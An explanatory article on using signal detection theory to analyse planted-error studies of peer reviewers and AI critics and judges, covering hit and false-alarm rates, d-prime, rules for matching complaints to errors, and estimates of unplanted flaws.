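# Signal detection analysis of error-detection studies: hits, false alarms and nitpicks

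## What planted-error studies measure, and why a catch rate is not enough

A planted-error study tests how well a reviewer finds mistakes. The experimenter inserts one or more errors into a document, a computer program or an AI model's answer, then counts how many of them the reviewer reports. Medical journals used the method in the 1990s to examine peer review, in which outside experts assess a paper before publication. Researchers now apply it to AI systems that check other AI systems, and to people who check work with an AI system's help. The method is attractive because the experimenter has a complete list of the planted errors, whereas nobody has a complete list of what is wrong with an ordinary document. The simplest result is the hit rate, or catch rate, which is the share of planted errors that the reviewer flags. A reviewer can have a higher hit rate because they are better at recognizing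 errors or because they flag more material, whether or not it is wrong. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, can separate these two explanations if the experimenter also records how reviewers respond to material without errors.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, built 19 tasks from real restaurant reviews. In one task, a user asks for the best French restaurant in Nashville and requires good food, good service and a modest price. The rater (the person or model that looks for errors) sees four candidate restaurants, seven excerpts from customers' reviews and an assistant's recommendation. In the flawed version, the assistant recommends Chateau West, which is too expensive; in one excerpt, a customer complains about an $80 meal. In the correct version, it recommends Le Sel, which meets all three requirements.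 Everything else on the screen stays the same. Five large language models served as raters, and each had to accept or reject every recommendation and give a reason. The researchers counted how many flawed and how many correct recommendations each model rejected.

The correct version serves as a clean document, meaning a control with no planted errors. A clean document may still have natural flaws. Early studies of peer review did not use such controls.

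Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn took a paper that a weekly medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses with its authors' permission, and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. Of these, 221 replied. The median reviewer commented on two of the eight weaknesses, and nobody commented on more than five. A summary with these results appeared in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997), and the full study was published in 1998. Smith (1997), then editor of the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ), added in his editorial *Peer review* that 16% of the reviewers found none. A larger trial at the BMJ gave similar figures. *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, by Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), reported on 607 reviewers and three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors inserted. On average the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the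 first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30% each time.

Such counts are a risky measure of how well reviewers spot errors, as an earlier report on the same trial shows. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) compared reviewers who had a day of face-to-face training, reviewers who used a self-teaching package, and an untrained control group. On the next paper, the self-taught group found an average of 3.14 major errors and the face-to-face group found 2.96, against 2.13 in the control group. But the trained reviewers had also become harsher. In the self-taught group 92% recommended rejection, and in the face-to-face group 84% did, against 76% of the control group.

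The trial cannot show whether training taught reviewers to recognise errors or simply to find fault, because all three papers contained planted errors and the researchers regarded rejection as the right recommendation. No reviewer saw a sound manuscript, on which harshness would have counted as a mistake. A reviewer who had learned to spot biased randomisation would have earned the same credit as one who had learned to object to the randomisation in every paper.

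### The four outcomes

Suppose a rater receives some documents with a planted error and some without, and gives one verdict on each. There are four possible outcomes.

| | Rater flags the document | Rater passes the document |
|---|---|---|
| Document with a planted error | Hit | Miss |
| Clean document | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The name "correct rejection" is awkward because it refers to accepting a sound document. The rater rejects the idea that the document contains an error. In the restaurant study, a model that presses "reject" on a sound recommendation therefore produces a false alarm.

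Two rates summarise the table. The hit rate, H, is the number of hits divided by the number of documents with a planted error. The false-alarm rate, F, is the number of false alarms divided by the number of clean documents. The miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F, so neither adds information. The pair (H, F) is the rater's operating point, and a study that reports only catches leaves out F.

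### Evidence and a threshold

Signal detection theory assumes that reading a document gives the rater some amount of evidence that something is wrong, which we can treat as a single number. Flawed documents produce more evidence on average than clean ones, but the amount varies. A subtle error may produce almost none, while an unusual but valid method in a clean paper may produce a lot. If we plot how often each amount occurs, we get two overlapping bell-shaped curves, one for clean documents and, further to the right, one for flawed documents.

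In the theory, the rater turns evidence into a verdict by applying a threshold, flagging every document whose evidence lies above it and passing the rest. The hit rate is the share of the flawed curve above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the clean curve above it. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but also raises more false alarms, while raising it reduces both rates. As long as the curves overlap, no threshold eliminates false alarms without adding misses. To catch more errors at the same false-alarm rate, the rater must get better at telling flawed material from sound material, which moves the curves apart.

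Zhou and Liao (2022), in *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition*, used this framework on a task with the same structure as a planted-error study. They showed construction workers 60 building-site scenes, each photographed once with a hazard and once after its correction, and asked them to judge each picture "hazardous" or "safe". Some workers may do badly because hazardous and safe scenes look alike to them. Others may see the difference but want a lot of evidence before they report a hazard. Training in what hazards look like would help the first group but do little for the second.

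The theory gives each of these properties a number. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The criterion, c, says where the threshold lies:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z takes a proportion p and returns the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve's area to its left. The point is measured in standard deviations from the centre. Thus z(0.50) is 0, because half the area lies to the left of the centre, while z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Spreadsheets offer the function as the inverse of the normal distribution. A ten-point rise in hit rate adds much more to z near either end of the scale than in the middle. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.25, while going from 89% to 99% adds 1.10.

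The formulas follow from the picture. The clean curve is centred at 0 and the flawed curve at d′, both have a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is at k. The share of the clean curve above k is F, so k = −z(F). The share of the flawed curve above k is H, so d′ − k = z(H). Adding the two equations gives d′ = z(H) − z(F). The criterion c is the distance from the midpoint between the curves to the threshold, k − d′/2, and substituting for k and d′ gives c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2. A rater with a positive c needs more evidence than the midpoint supplies before flagging an error, and a rater with a negative c needs less.

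The derivation assumes normal curves of equal width. If the widths differ, d′ changes somewhat as the threshold moves, which is one reason some researchers prefer other indices.

### Three raters

Take 50 documents with one planted error each and 50 clean documents that really are free of error. Three raters judge all 100.

| Rater | Hits (of 50) | False alarms (of 50) | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
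| A | 30 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| B | 40 | 12 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 1.55 | −0.07 |
| C | 40 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.12 | 0.22 |

For rater A, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28. Their difference is 1.53, and half their sum, with the sign reversed, is 0.51. Rater A is cautious and passes a document unless the evidence of an error is fairly strong.

Catch counts alone are misleading here. B caught 40 errors to A's 30, but B's sensitivity is practically the same as A's (a single extra hit for A would have moved d′ by more than the gap between them). B caught more by flagging more of everything, including seven more clean documents. C also caught 40 errors, with fewer than half of B's false alarms. If some aid or training moves people from A's results to C's, that is evidence that it helps them see errors, whereas a move to B's results is evidence only that it makes them more willing to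 flag things.

That does not make B a worse reviewer to employ than A. When missed errors matter much more than needless queries, B's threshold may be the better one. But A could adopt the same threshold. If A's sensitivity stays fixed and the threshold is lowered until A flags 12 clean documents, the model predicts 40 hits, exactly B's score. It predicts 47 hits if A flags half of the clean documents, and 15 if A flags only one. The same rater, with the same sensitivity, can thus produce a catch rate anywhere from 30% to 94%.

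In the extreme case, a rater who flags every document without reading it has a perfect catch rate, catching all 50 errors, but also flags all 50 clean documents. The formula for d′ can't be applied directly to these rates because z(1) is infinite, so analysts move extreme rates slightly inwards before applying z. Zhou and Liao replace a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials. With 50 documents of each kind, both rates become 0.99, so d′ is 0 and c is −2.33. These values indicate that the rater has no ability to tell flawed documents from clean ones and is extremely ready to flag.

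Real raters can drift in that direction. Chen and colleagues also varied the account that came with each recommendation, from no account at all to a long one stating that the assistant had checked every requirement. When the review excerpts weren't labelled with the restaurant they described, the pooled hit rate stayed at about 99% or above, while the false-alarm rate climbed from 39% with no account to 60% with the longest. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, fell from 80% to 70%. A reader who saw only the hit rate would have missed the change, and the accuracy figures alone might have suggested that the models had become less able. The researchers interpret the change as more suspicion with no loss of ability, since c went from −0.94 to −1.58 while d′ hardly moved (2.42 and 2.68).

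False alarms clearly rose, but it is less certain that d′ held steady. When raters catch nearly every error, d′ depends on a handful of misses. The models missed about four of the 285 flawed recommendations that came with no account, and none of those that came with the longest one. If they had caught those four, the same calculation would have shown d′ falling from about 3.2 to 2.7. For Qwen3-Next-80B, the model whose behaviour changed most, false alarms rose from 58% to 96%, and d′ calculated from the published figures fell from about 2.2 to below 1. Even this drop may not reflect a real loss of ability, because a hit rate already at its ceiling cannot rise as the threshold falls. Testing with errors that are harder to find would have shown whether ability had declined.

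### When the labels run the other way

Which verdict counts as "positive" is a convention. Chen and colleagues state that they count a rejection as positive, which is a natural choice in a study of error-finding. A paper about checking answers may just as naturally count "this answer is correct" as positive. Its "false positive" is then a wrong answer that the rater accepted, which is a miss in the table above, and its "false negative" is a correct answer that the rater rejected, which is a false alarm. Before comparing rates across papers, it is worth checking which verdict each paper counts as positive.

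Swapping the labels is easy to correct for, because it leaves d′ unchanged and reverses the sign of c. Rater A would still have a d′ of 1.53, but c would become −0.51, indicating a readiness to accept. The word "sensitivity" can also mislead. In medicine and machine learning it commonly means the hit rate, which is the same for B and C, but in signal detection theory it means d′, which differs a good deal between them.

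### One verdict or an open list

The analysis so far depends on the rater giving one verdict per document. Peer reviewers and AI critics that comment on code instead produce an open list of complaints, with no limit on number or subject, so their output does not fit the four-cell table.

One difficulty is that a single paper can produce several outcomes. Suppose a reviewer makes ten complaints about a paper with nine planted errors, and that three complaints match planted errors and the other seven are wrong. The reviewer then has three hits, six misses and seven false alarms from one paper.

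The more serious problem is that correct rejections have no natural count. To turn seven false alarms into a rate, we must divide by the number of sound things in the paper that the reviewer might have complained about. If we count sentences, and 200 of them are sound, F is 3.5% and d′ is about 1.4. If we count paragraphs, and 40 of them are sound, F is 17.5% and d′ is about 0.5. Measured sensitivity falls by nearly two thirds because the analyst chose a different unit, even though the reviewer did the same thing in both cases.

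An open list also lets the rater decide when to stop. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a reviewer described receiving the BMJ's paper with eight planted errors without knowing it was a test. The reviewer had called the paper unpublishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted fuller comments. That review would score at most three out of eight, but the reviewer may have noticed other errors without mentioning them. Schroter and colleagues say that some reviewers in their own trial may also have stopped once they had found enough to condemn the paper. A low count on an open list can therefore reflect any combination of poor detection, a high threshold for reporting errors and a lack of interest in continuing.

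Collapsing each list into a verdict, so that any complaint counts as a flag, would do little to fix the table for peer review. A reviewer who can always think of something to say would flag every paper, sound or not, and so have the same hit and false-alarm rates as a rater who flags everything without reading. Asking for a separate verdict works better, as Chen and colleagues did when they required each model to accept or reject and explain why. To study the complaints themselves, researchers need a method designed for them, such as free-response analysis, which counts false alarms per document and so does not require a count of correct rejections.

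## Deciding whether a complaint matches the planted error

When reviewers write free-form critiques, a judge, either a person or a model, must read each complaint and decide whether it describes the planted error. The hit rate depends on how strict the judge is, so two studies with the same errors and reviewers can report quite different hit rates.

Scoring starts with a reference description of the error. The experimenter should write it when inserting the error, because a description written later might drift towards what the reviewers happened to say. It needs to give the location, the original and altered text, and the reason why the alteration is wrong. Take this invented Python function, which should average the last n values in a list:

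```
1  def recent_average(values, n):
2      recent = values[-n:]
3      return sum(recent) / n
```

Line 3 originally divided by `len(recent)`, the number of values present. The experimenter changed the divisor to `n` and wrote: "Line 3 divides by n even when the list holds fewer than n values, so the average is wrong." Given the values 10, 20 and 30 with n = 5, the function returns 12, but the correct average is 20. Four reviewers each make one complaint.

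| Complaint | Right place? | Right reason? |
|---|---|---|
| "Line 3 gives the wrong average if there are fewer than n values, because it still divides by n." | Yes | Yes |
| "Line 3 rounds the average down to a whole number." | Yes | No |
| "The function may give wrong results for some inputs." | Not stated | Too general to tell |
| "Line 1 needs a comment explaining what the function does." | No | No |

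The location test compares the passage the reviewer points to with the passage the experimenter changed. It needs some tolerance because a reviewer can find the error while naming a different line, for example by objecting that line 2 can return fewer than n values, which makes the division that follows wrong. If the experimenter changes a number in a paper's abstract so that it contradicts the main text, a reviewer may quote either passage.

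The second complaint passes the location test, but its stated reason is false because this kind of division in Python does not round. Testing the reason as well excludes it. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) used such a test in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, where language models checked answers that cited internet standards, some of which a newer standard had replaced. The models had to give one of six reasons for every complaint, and the researchers counted a hit only when a model named the cited document and gave "replaced" as the reason. A model that flagged the right document but reported a content error earned no credit.

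The complaint "wrong results for some inputs" may be true of the function with the planted error, but it is also true of many others. One workable rule is to count a complaint as a match only if a programmer who had nothing else to go on would know what to fix. That rule excludes "wrong results for some inputs", but "line 3 may fail on short lists" is debatable because it gives the place and the condition without the mechanism. It is better to record such cases as partial matches and calculate the hit rate with and without them. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) did something similar with two matching procedures, a strict one based on overlapping quotations and a generous one in which a small model decides, and reported both results because they disagreed.

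How a study scores unspecific answers can change its result a good deal. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, four language models examined solution steps with planted conceptual mistakes. They labelled at most about a third of these steps as errors. When the researchers also accepted the label "Other", the count rose to as many as 33 of 60.

### A mechanical rule

Some researchers use a formula to decide. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and used a point system to match reviewers' complaints to them. A complaint earns 3 points for naming the same line as the error's reference description, or 1 point for naming a line within five of it. It earns up to 4 more points depending on how many of the description's keywords it contains, and 1 for giving the same error type. A complaint needs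 at least 2 points to match. Each complaint can match only one error, and each error counts only once per review.

Under this rule, the complaint about rounding is a hit, because naming line 3 is enough. The request for a comment on line 1 would also be a hit if its author happened to choose the right error type, because the function is so short that every line is within five lines of the error. Song acknowledges that a complaint can earn credit for its location alone, without identifying the error, and did not check the matches by hand. The formula can also be too strict. The reference descriptions were in Korean, but 20 of the 30 reviews in one run of one condition were in English, so a correct complaint could share few keywords with its description.

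### Critique-bug inclusion in the CriticGPT study

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI had people decide whether a critique matched a known bug. The team trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that critiques code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into Python code written by ChatGPT and to explain each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The contractors could consult an AI critic, and the researchers asked them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. They did not enforce this strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find, so catch rates on this set are a poor guide to how often a critic would catch ordinary bugs. A second set used bugs that contractors had already noticed in ChatGPT's answers.

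For the evaluation, contractors saw the description of the bug and four critiques of the code side by side, without knowing who or what had written each one. They rated every critique on scales from 1 to 7. The question for the measure called critique-bug inclusion was "Did this critique point out the particular problem described just above?" A 1 meant that the critique definitely missed it, a 4 that the contractor was unsure and a 7 that the critique definitely included it. Other questions covered nitpicks, invented problems, conciseness and comprehensiveness, meaning that the critique leaves out no clear and severe problem.

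Contractors agreed with one another more about critique-bug inclusion than about nitpicks or comprehensiveness. McAleese and colleagues attribute this to the question being more objective. A contractor judges inclusion by comparing two short texts, the bug description and the critique. Judging comprehensiveness requires first working out what else is seriously wrong with the code, and two people may find different things. A verdict on nitpicks also depends on how much a small flaw matters to the person judging it. Contractors also agreed more often about which of two critiques was better overall when they had a description of a planted bug to refer to.

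Partial matches remain a problem even when raters agree about inclusion. To get a catch rate from a seven-point scale, an analyst must choose a cut-off, and vague complaints will probably score near the middle. People who insert errors also should not judge their own critiques. When contractors in the study did this while producing training data, their ratings were typically higher than those from independent re-rating, so the researchers made sure that nobody rated their own work in the evaluation.

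### A panel of judge models

Human judging becomes expensive when many reviewers examine many documents. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and tested twelve AI reviewers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged whether the reviews identified the planted errors. Each model received the review and the records of the planted errors. For every error, it returned a verdict, a confidence level, the matching passage and a reason, and the majority verdict was used. If the verdicts were uncertain or ambiguously split, Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone judged the case again, this time with the full paper.

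The three judges were unanimous in 93.5% of 4,084 decisions, but the researchers still escalated 34.9% of the cases, mostly because the judges were uncertain, not because they disagreed. The second look confirmed the first majority in 92.3% of the escalated cases. The model that took the second look had already voted in the first round, so this agreement is weaker support for the majority than it seems.

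Raw agreement can be high because of chance or because the cases are easy to judge. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), an evaluation of language models as judges, compares raw agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On one benchmark, judges that matched the reference label 80% to 85% of the time had a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance does not explain the agreement that Zubeldia and colleagues found, however. Their judges credited about 40% of the planted errors. Three judges who voted "detected" at random at that rate would be unanimous about 28% of the time, and the actual kappa for each pair of judges was about 0.9. Many of the cases may still have been easy to judge, since two of the twelve reviewers found fewer than 3% of the errors and accounted for about a sixth of the decisions.

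Judges also agreed more when they had an answer key, as OpenAI's contractors did. Votes on the planted errors correlated at 0.90 to 0.93 between judges, compared with 0.32 to 0.58 for a similar panel that assessed general complaints about clean copies without a key.

If all three judges accept vague complaints too readily, they will agree with one another, but the hit rate will be too high. Zubeldia and colleagues tested whether judges favoured reviews written by models from their own company and found no sign of it. They point out that the test cannot detect a preference that all three judges share, such as a liking for a certain style of prose. In *EngTrace*, the judges that compared solution steps showed almost no favouritism towards related models, yet each judge accepted at least 90% of the incorrect steps from every model tested except one.

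The panel's verdicts can only be validated against careful human judgement, and there is little evidence of this kind. One of the researchers judged the reviews of a single astrophysics paper without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with the panel on 127 of 132 decisions (96.2%). In all five disagreements, the panel had credited a hit that the researcher rejected. If mistakes were equally likely in either direction, all five would fall on the same side only one time in sixteen, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Disagreement was more frequent among credited hits than overall, since the researcher rejected five of the panel's 46, or about one in nine. With only one human judge, there is no way to tell who was right in those five cases.

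*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) used a model to judge whether audit findings matched known, rather than planted, vulnerabilities. Two doctoral students in security independently judged 50 sampled findings and agreed on all of them. The model agreed with them on 48 and rejected a genuine match in each of the other two. The researchers then examined every match the model had accepted in the whole evaluation and found one mistake. Checking the accepted matches is a good use of limited human time when the worry is an inflated hit rate.

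### Chance hits and how to measure them

A lenient matching rule lets a critique score hits without finding anything. Suppose a vague complaint has a 10% chance of passing as a match for whatever error the experimenter planted. A critique with five such complaints then has a 41% chance of at least one match (1 − 0.9⁵, if the chances are independent). If a stricter rule cuts the chance per complaint to 1%, the figure falls to about 5%. The risk is greater when a single match is enough. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), for example, counts an identification as successful if any one of the excerpts a model picks out corresponds to a planted error.

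To measure how often critiques match by chance, researchers can score each one against the planted error from a different document. They keep the judge, instructions and matching rule the same and swap only the reference descriptions. The critic never saw the other document, so any match is due to chance. The share of swapped pairs that the judge counts as matches is the chance-match rate, m.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to ordinary reviews in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* They measured the share of GPT-4's comments on a paper that overlapped with a human reviewer's, then measured it again after reassigning GPT-4's comments to other papers. For journals in the *Nature* family, where they swapped comments only within the same journal and category, the overlap fell from 30.85% to 0.43%. For ICLR, a machine-learning conference,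 it fell from 39.23% to 3.91%. More overlap may have remained at ICLR because its papers cover a narrower subject, and a request for experiments on more datasets would suit many of them.

The chance-match rate also allows a rough correction. Let t be the share of planted errors that a reviewer really identifies, and suppose that the judge credits all of these and a share m of the rest. The observed hit rate is then h = t + (1 − t)m, which gives

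t = (h − m) / (1 − m)

A terse reviewer might have a hit rate of 50% and a chance-match rate of 2%, while a vaguer one has rates of 60% and 30%. After correction for chance matches, their hit rates are 49% and 43%, so the terse reviewer ranks higher. Using a single chance-match rate for the whole study would hide this reversal, so each reviewer needs a separate rate.

The swap should be as hard to spot as possible. A judge can easily see that a complaint about galaxy masses does not match an error in a paper on neutron stars, so such pairs would understate the chance-match rate. Errors of the same type in similar documents make a fairer test. Errors planted in different copies of the same document are better still, provided that the judge sees only the critique and the reference description. Zubeldia and colleagues made three copies of each paper, each with different errors, so they could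 score a review of one copy against the errors in another.

Swapping does not expose every undeserved hit. A false complaint about the right line, such as the one about rounding, will rarely match an error elsewhere, so someone still has to read the accepted matches. A reviewer may also make the right complaint out of habit. In a pilot run by Shah and colleagues, one model flagged almost every citation of an older document, whatever date the question was about. If such a model always gives "replaced" as its reason, it will match every planted error in both place and reason without comparing any dates. The researchers found the habit by showing the model the same answers with an earlier date, when the cited documents were still in force.

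## Scoring genuine flaws that nobody planted

Most documents used in planted-error studies already contain mistakes. Suppose an experimenter changes the sample size in a published paper, and a reviewer correctly reports that one of its equations has the wrong sign. The answer key lists only the changed sample size, so a mechanical scorer counts the reviewer's report as a false alarm. The wrong sign is an unplanted flaw, a genuine error that was in the material before the experimenter changed it.

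A capable reviewer finds more unplanted flaws than a weak one, so this kind of scoring penalizes the capable reviewer more. For example, two raters might review a set of papers with 20 planted errors and 15 unplanted flaws.

| Rater | Planted errors found | Unplanted flaws found | Invented complaints | Complaints that match the key | Complaints that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 12 | 9 | 3 | 12 of 24 (50%) | 21 of 24 (88%) |
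| E | 10 | 2 | 6 | 10 of 18 (56%) | 12 of 18 (67%) |

Precision is the share of complaints that are correct. D made 3 false complaints and E made 6, but scoring by the answer key alone gives D 12 false alarms and E 8. D then has the lower precision. The error also distorts any score that includes precision, such as F1, which combines precision with the hit rate.

### Four ways to treat an unmatched complaint

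The simplest policy is to count every complaint that matches no planted flaw as false. Song did this, and acknowledges that it penalizes reviewers for correctly reporting a defect that was already in the program. Precision in his ten review conditions ranged from 21% to 35%, but he did not check by hand how many of the unmatched complaints were true.

Where researchers have checked apparent false positives, many have turned out to be valid. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) describes a system that looks for limitations that a scientific paper fails to mention. The researchers hand-sorted 100 of the system's outputs that matched no entry in the answer key. Forty were right but more specific than the key's entries, 27 were plausibly valid, 20 named limitations that the paper had already stated, and only 13 were incorrect. The 20 restatements fail at this task, though they are not false. Even if we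 count them as errors, two thirds of the apparent false positives were right or plausibly valid.

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, found something similar with planted contradictions. They altered one claim in a set of source passages, for instance changing a 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games to 35%. Models answered questions from the altered passages, and judge models then checked the answers against the originals. If a judge flagged an answer that had avoided the planted claim, the flag counted as a false positive. Human reviewers examined 25 of these cases and found another real error in 22. The rest were labelling mistakes or unclear, and none was a genuine false alarm. The researchers picked cases to cover different kinds of answer, so the result explains where such flags come from but can't be used to estimate how often judges are wrong.

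A second policy is to ignore unmatched complaints and report only the hit rate. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026), a study of AI code review, uses this policy because an unmatched comment may raise a valid concern. The policy is fair to D, but it does not penalize invented complaints. E could add fifty more without lowering its score, and might match a planted error or two by luck.

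Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran eleven AI systems on them, but did not judge whether findings that matched no planted error were correct. Reviewer3, a commercial tool, caught the fewest planted errors, 30, and produced 125 findings. GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning caught 66 and produced 704. If every unmatched finding were false, Reviewer3 would have the highest precision of the eleven systems (24%) and GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning the lowest (9%). If most of them were true, the order could easily be reversed. Nobody can tell from the published counts which is closer to the truth, and Litvak says the study did not measure precision.

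Researchers who evaluate search engines have the same difficulty with documents that no judge has read. *Assessing Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoffs in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems Without Using Relevance Judgments* (2015) lists three responses: treat such documents as irrelevant, drop them, or report the range of possible scores. A range would at least show the uncertainty here. D's precision is between 50% and 100%, and E's is between 56% and 100%, so the answer key gives no reason to rank either above the other.

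Narrowing the range requires adjudication, which means deciding whether each unmatched complaint is true. Zubeldia and colleagues did this for complaints about clean copies. Judge models checked disputed citations with the cited papers attached, a program recalculated disputed numbers, and computer algebra tested disputed mathematics. These checks classified each complaint as a confirmed issue, a false positive or ambiguous. The mathematics check was a module of Skepthical, the researchers' own reviewer and one of the twelve systems under test, so a mistake built into that module could go undetected in both Skepthical's reviews and the adjudication.

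The results of adjudication also depend on the rule for doubtful cases. *SWE-PRBench* (2026), a benchmark of code review, sorts comments into confirmed, plausible and fabricated, and counts an unmatched comment as plausible unless the judge marks it as fabricated. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), a language model checked reviewers' claims about 101 papers and could refute a claim only by quoting at least eight consecutive words of the paper against it. Rules like these favour raters whose false complaints are hard to disprove. A rule that required proof of each flaw would instead hurt raters who find subtle ones. Experts who miss a subtle flaw may also reject a correct complaint about it.

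The most ambitious approach is to pool all raters' complaints, verify them, and add the true ones to the answer key. If E's two unplanted flaws are among D's nine, the pooled key for the example has 29 entries, of which D finds 21 (72%) and E finds 12 (41%). Both percentages are too high because the key omits the six unplanted flaws that neither rater found. Of all 35 flaws, D found 60% and E found 34%.

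Pooling also favours the raters who contributed to the pool. Suppose a newcomer, F, finds 12 planted errors and nine unplanted flaws, of which three are in the pool and six are the ones D missed. F has found as many errors as D but scores 15 out of 29 (52%), and the six new discoveries count as false alarms. Verifying F's unmatched complaints, enlarging the key and rescoring everyone would correct this, giving D and F 21 out of 35 each.

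This bias is well known from TREC, a long-running series of search-engine evaluations. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022) explains that TREC's judges read only the top results from a diverse set of systems, and that scorers treat everything outside this pool as irrelevant. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) took one family of search models at a time and removed the documents that only that family had contributed to the pool. On three datasets this put 19 pairs of systems in the wrong order, while on a fourth, where the families' results overlapped more, it changed no rankings. Judging the unjudged documents that each newly added system returned corrected all 19 errors.

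Pooled keys for code review still seem far from complete. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *CodeReviewBench*, examined a key of 136 issues in 50 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. Later rounds of curation kept finding real issues that earlier rounds had missed. The researchers also grouped the unmatched comments of 20 review tools and found 41 concerns missing from the key that at least three independent families of tools had raised. Many of the most common ones were genuine bugs, including an off-by-one error that ten tools reported. Still, the 41 concerns should not all be added automatically, because tools with similar training may make the same mistake. The key also contained mistaken entries, such as one that listed an unimplemented method as a flaw even though the programmer had confirmed that the design was intentional.

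Planted errors can be used to test how complete a pool is. Together, Litvak's eleven systems caught 93 of the 100 planted errors. The seven they missed were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the authors had reported every measure they took. If those seven had been unplanted flaws, a pool built from the same systems would have left them out without anyone knowing.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

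Software testers have long planted errors for a different purpose, to estimate how many real ones a program still contains. The usual calculation, associated with the computer scientist Harlan Mills, assumes that testers find planted and unplanted errors at the same rate. Let S be the number of planted errors and s the number found, and let N be the unknown number of unplanted flaws and n the number found. Then n/N = s/S, which gives

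N = n × S / s

Rater D found 12 of the 20 planted errors and nine unplanted flaws. If D finds both kinds at the same rate, there are about 9 × 20 / 12 = 15 unplanted flaws, six of which D missed. This estimate is rough because there are so few errors. If D had found ten planted errors, the estimate would have been 18, and with 14 it would have been about 13. Someone must also verify first that the nine flaws are genuine. If D's three invented complaints were counted as flaws, the estimate would rise to 20.

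The estimate assumes that planted and unplanted errors are equally easy to find, or, as *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* puts it, that the planted faults are representative of actual ones. If D finds 60% of planted errors but only 30% of unplanted flaws, the nine discoveries imply 30 flaws, twice the estimate. Planted errors that are unusually hard to find, like those OpenAI's contractors selected because an AI critic had missed them, bias the estimate upward.

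*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* reports a direct test of whether planted errors are as hard to find as unplanted ones. The experimenters took 17 Pascal programs that different people had written for the same task and made 408 versions with one planted error each. They measured difficulty by how long a program ran, on average, before it failed. Planted and unplanted errors both ranged widely in difficulty, and the experimenters took this as support for treating the two as roughly equal. The support is limited because two wide ranges can have different averages, and an error that rarely makes a program fail may still be obvious to someone who reads the code. Errors of the same type were not equally hard to find, contrary to another assumption of the method. Occasionally a planted error corrected an unplanted one.

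Detection rates can differ greatly between types of error. In Song's experiment, a fresh session of the model that had written the documents caught 48% of planted factual errors but only 13% of errors in which the document failed to handle some relevant context. At those rates, finding nine unplanted factual errors would suggest a total of about 19, while finding nine of the other type would suggest about 69. Litvak proposes a separate multiplier for each type, so that if systems catch 10% of a type, the estimated total is ten times the number they found. He adds that the method fails for types that no system can catch, because there are no discoveries to multiply.

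### Two reviewers and no planted errors

Capture–recapture estimates the number of flaws from the overlap between two reviewers. Ecologists use it to count animals. They mark the ones they catch, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Researchers brought it to software inspections in 1992, according to the review *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*.

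Suppose one reviewer finds nine unplanted flaws and another finds ten, with six in common. The first reviewer found six of the second's ten, so we estimate the first reviewer's catch rate at 60%. Nine flaws at a 60% catch rate imply 15 in total. In symbols, with n₁ and n₂ flaws found and m in common,

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Together the reviewers have found 13 different flaws, so the estimate leaves two undiscovered.

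The calculation assumes that the reviewers find flaws independently, so that one finding a flaw makes it neither more nor less likely that the other does. In practice, some flaws are conspicuous and both reviewers find them, while others escape both, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Song knew the true total, so his data show how far off the estimate can be. One AI reviewer matched 56 of the 150 planted errors and another, from a different developer, matched 64, with 35 in common. The formula gives 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102 errors. The two had found 85 between them, so an analyst without the answer key would have estimated that 17 remained, when 65 did.

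Software engineers found the same bias with human inspectors. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam report that software development does not fully satisfy the method's assumptions, so it underestimates the number of remaining faults. They propose a correction based on past experience. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found no model accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Using two copies of the same AI model is a poor way to reach four, because their findings overlap more. In Song's study, repeated reviews by one model shared 52% to 62% of the errors they found, compared with 37% to 46% for reviews by different models.

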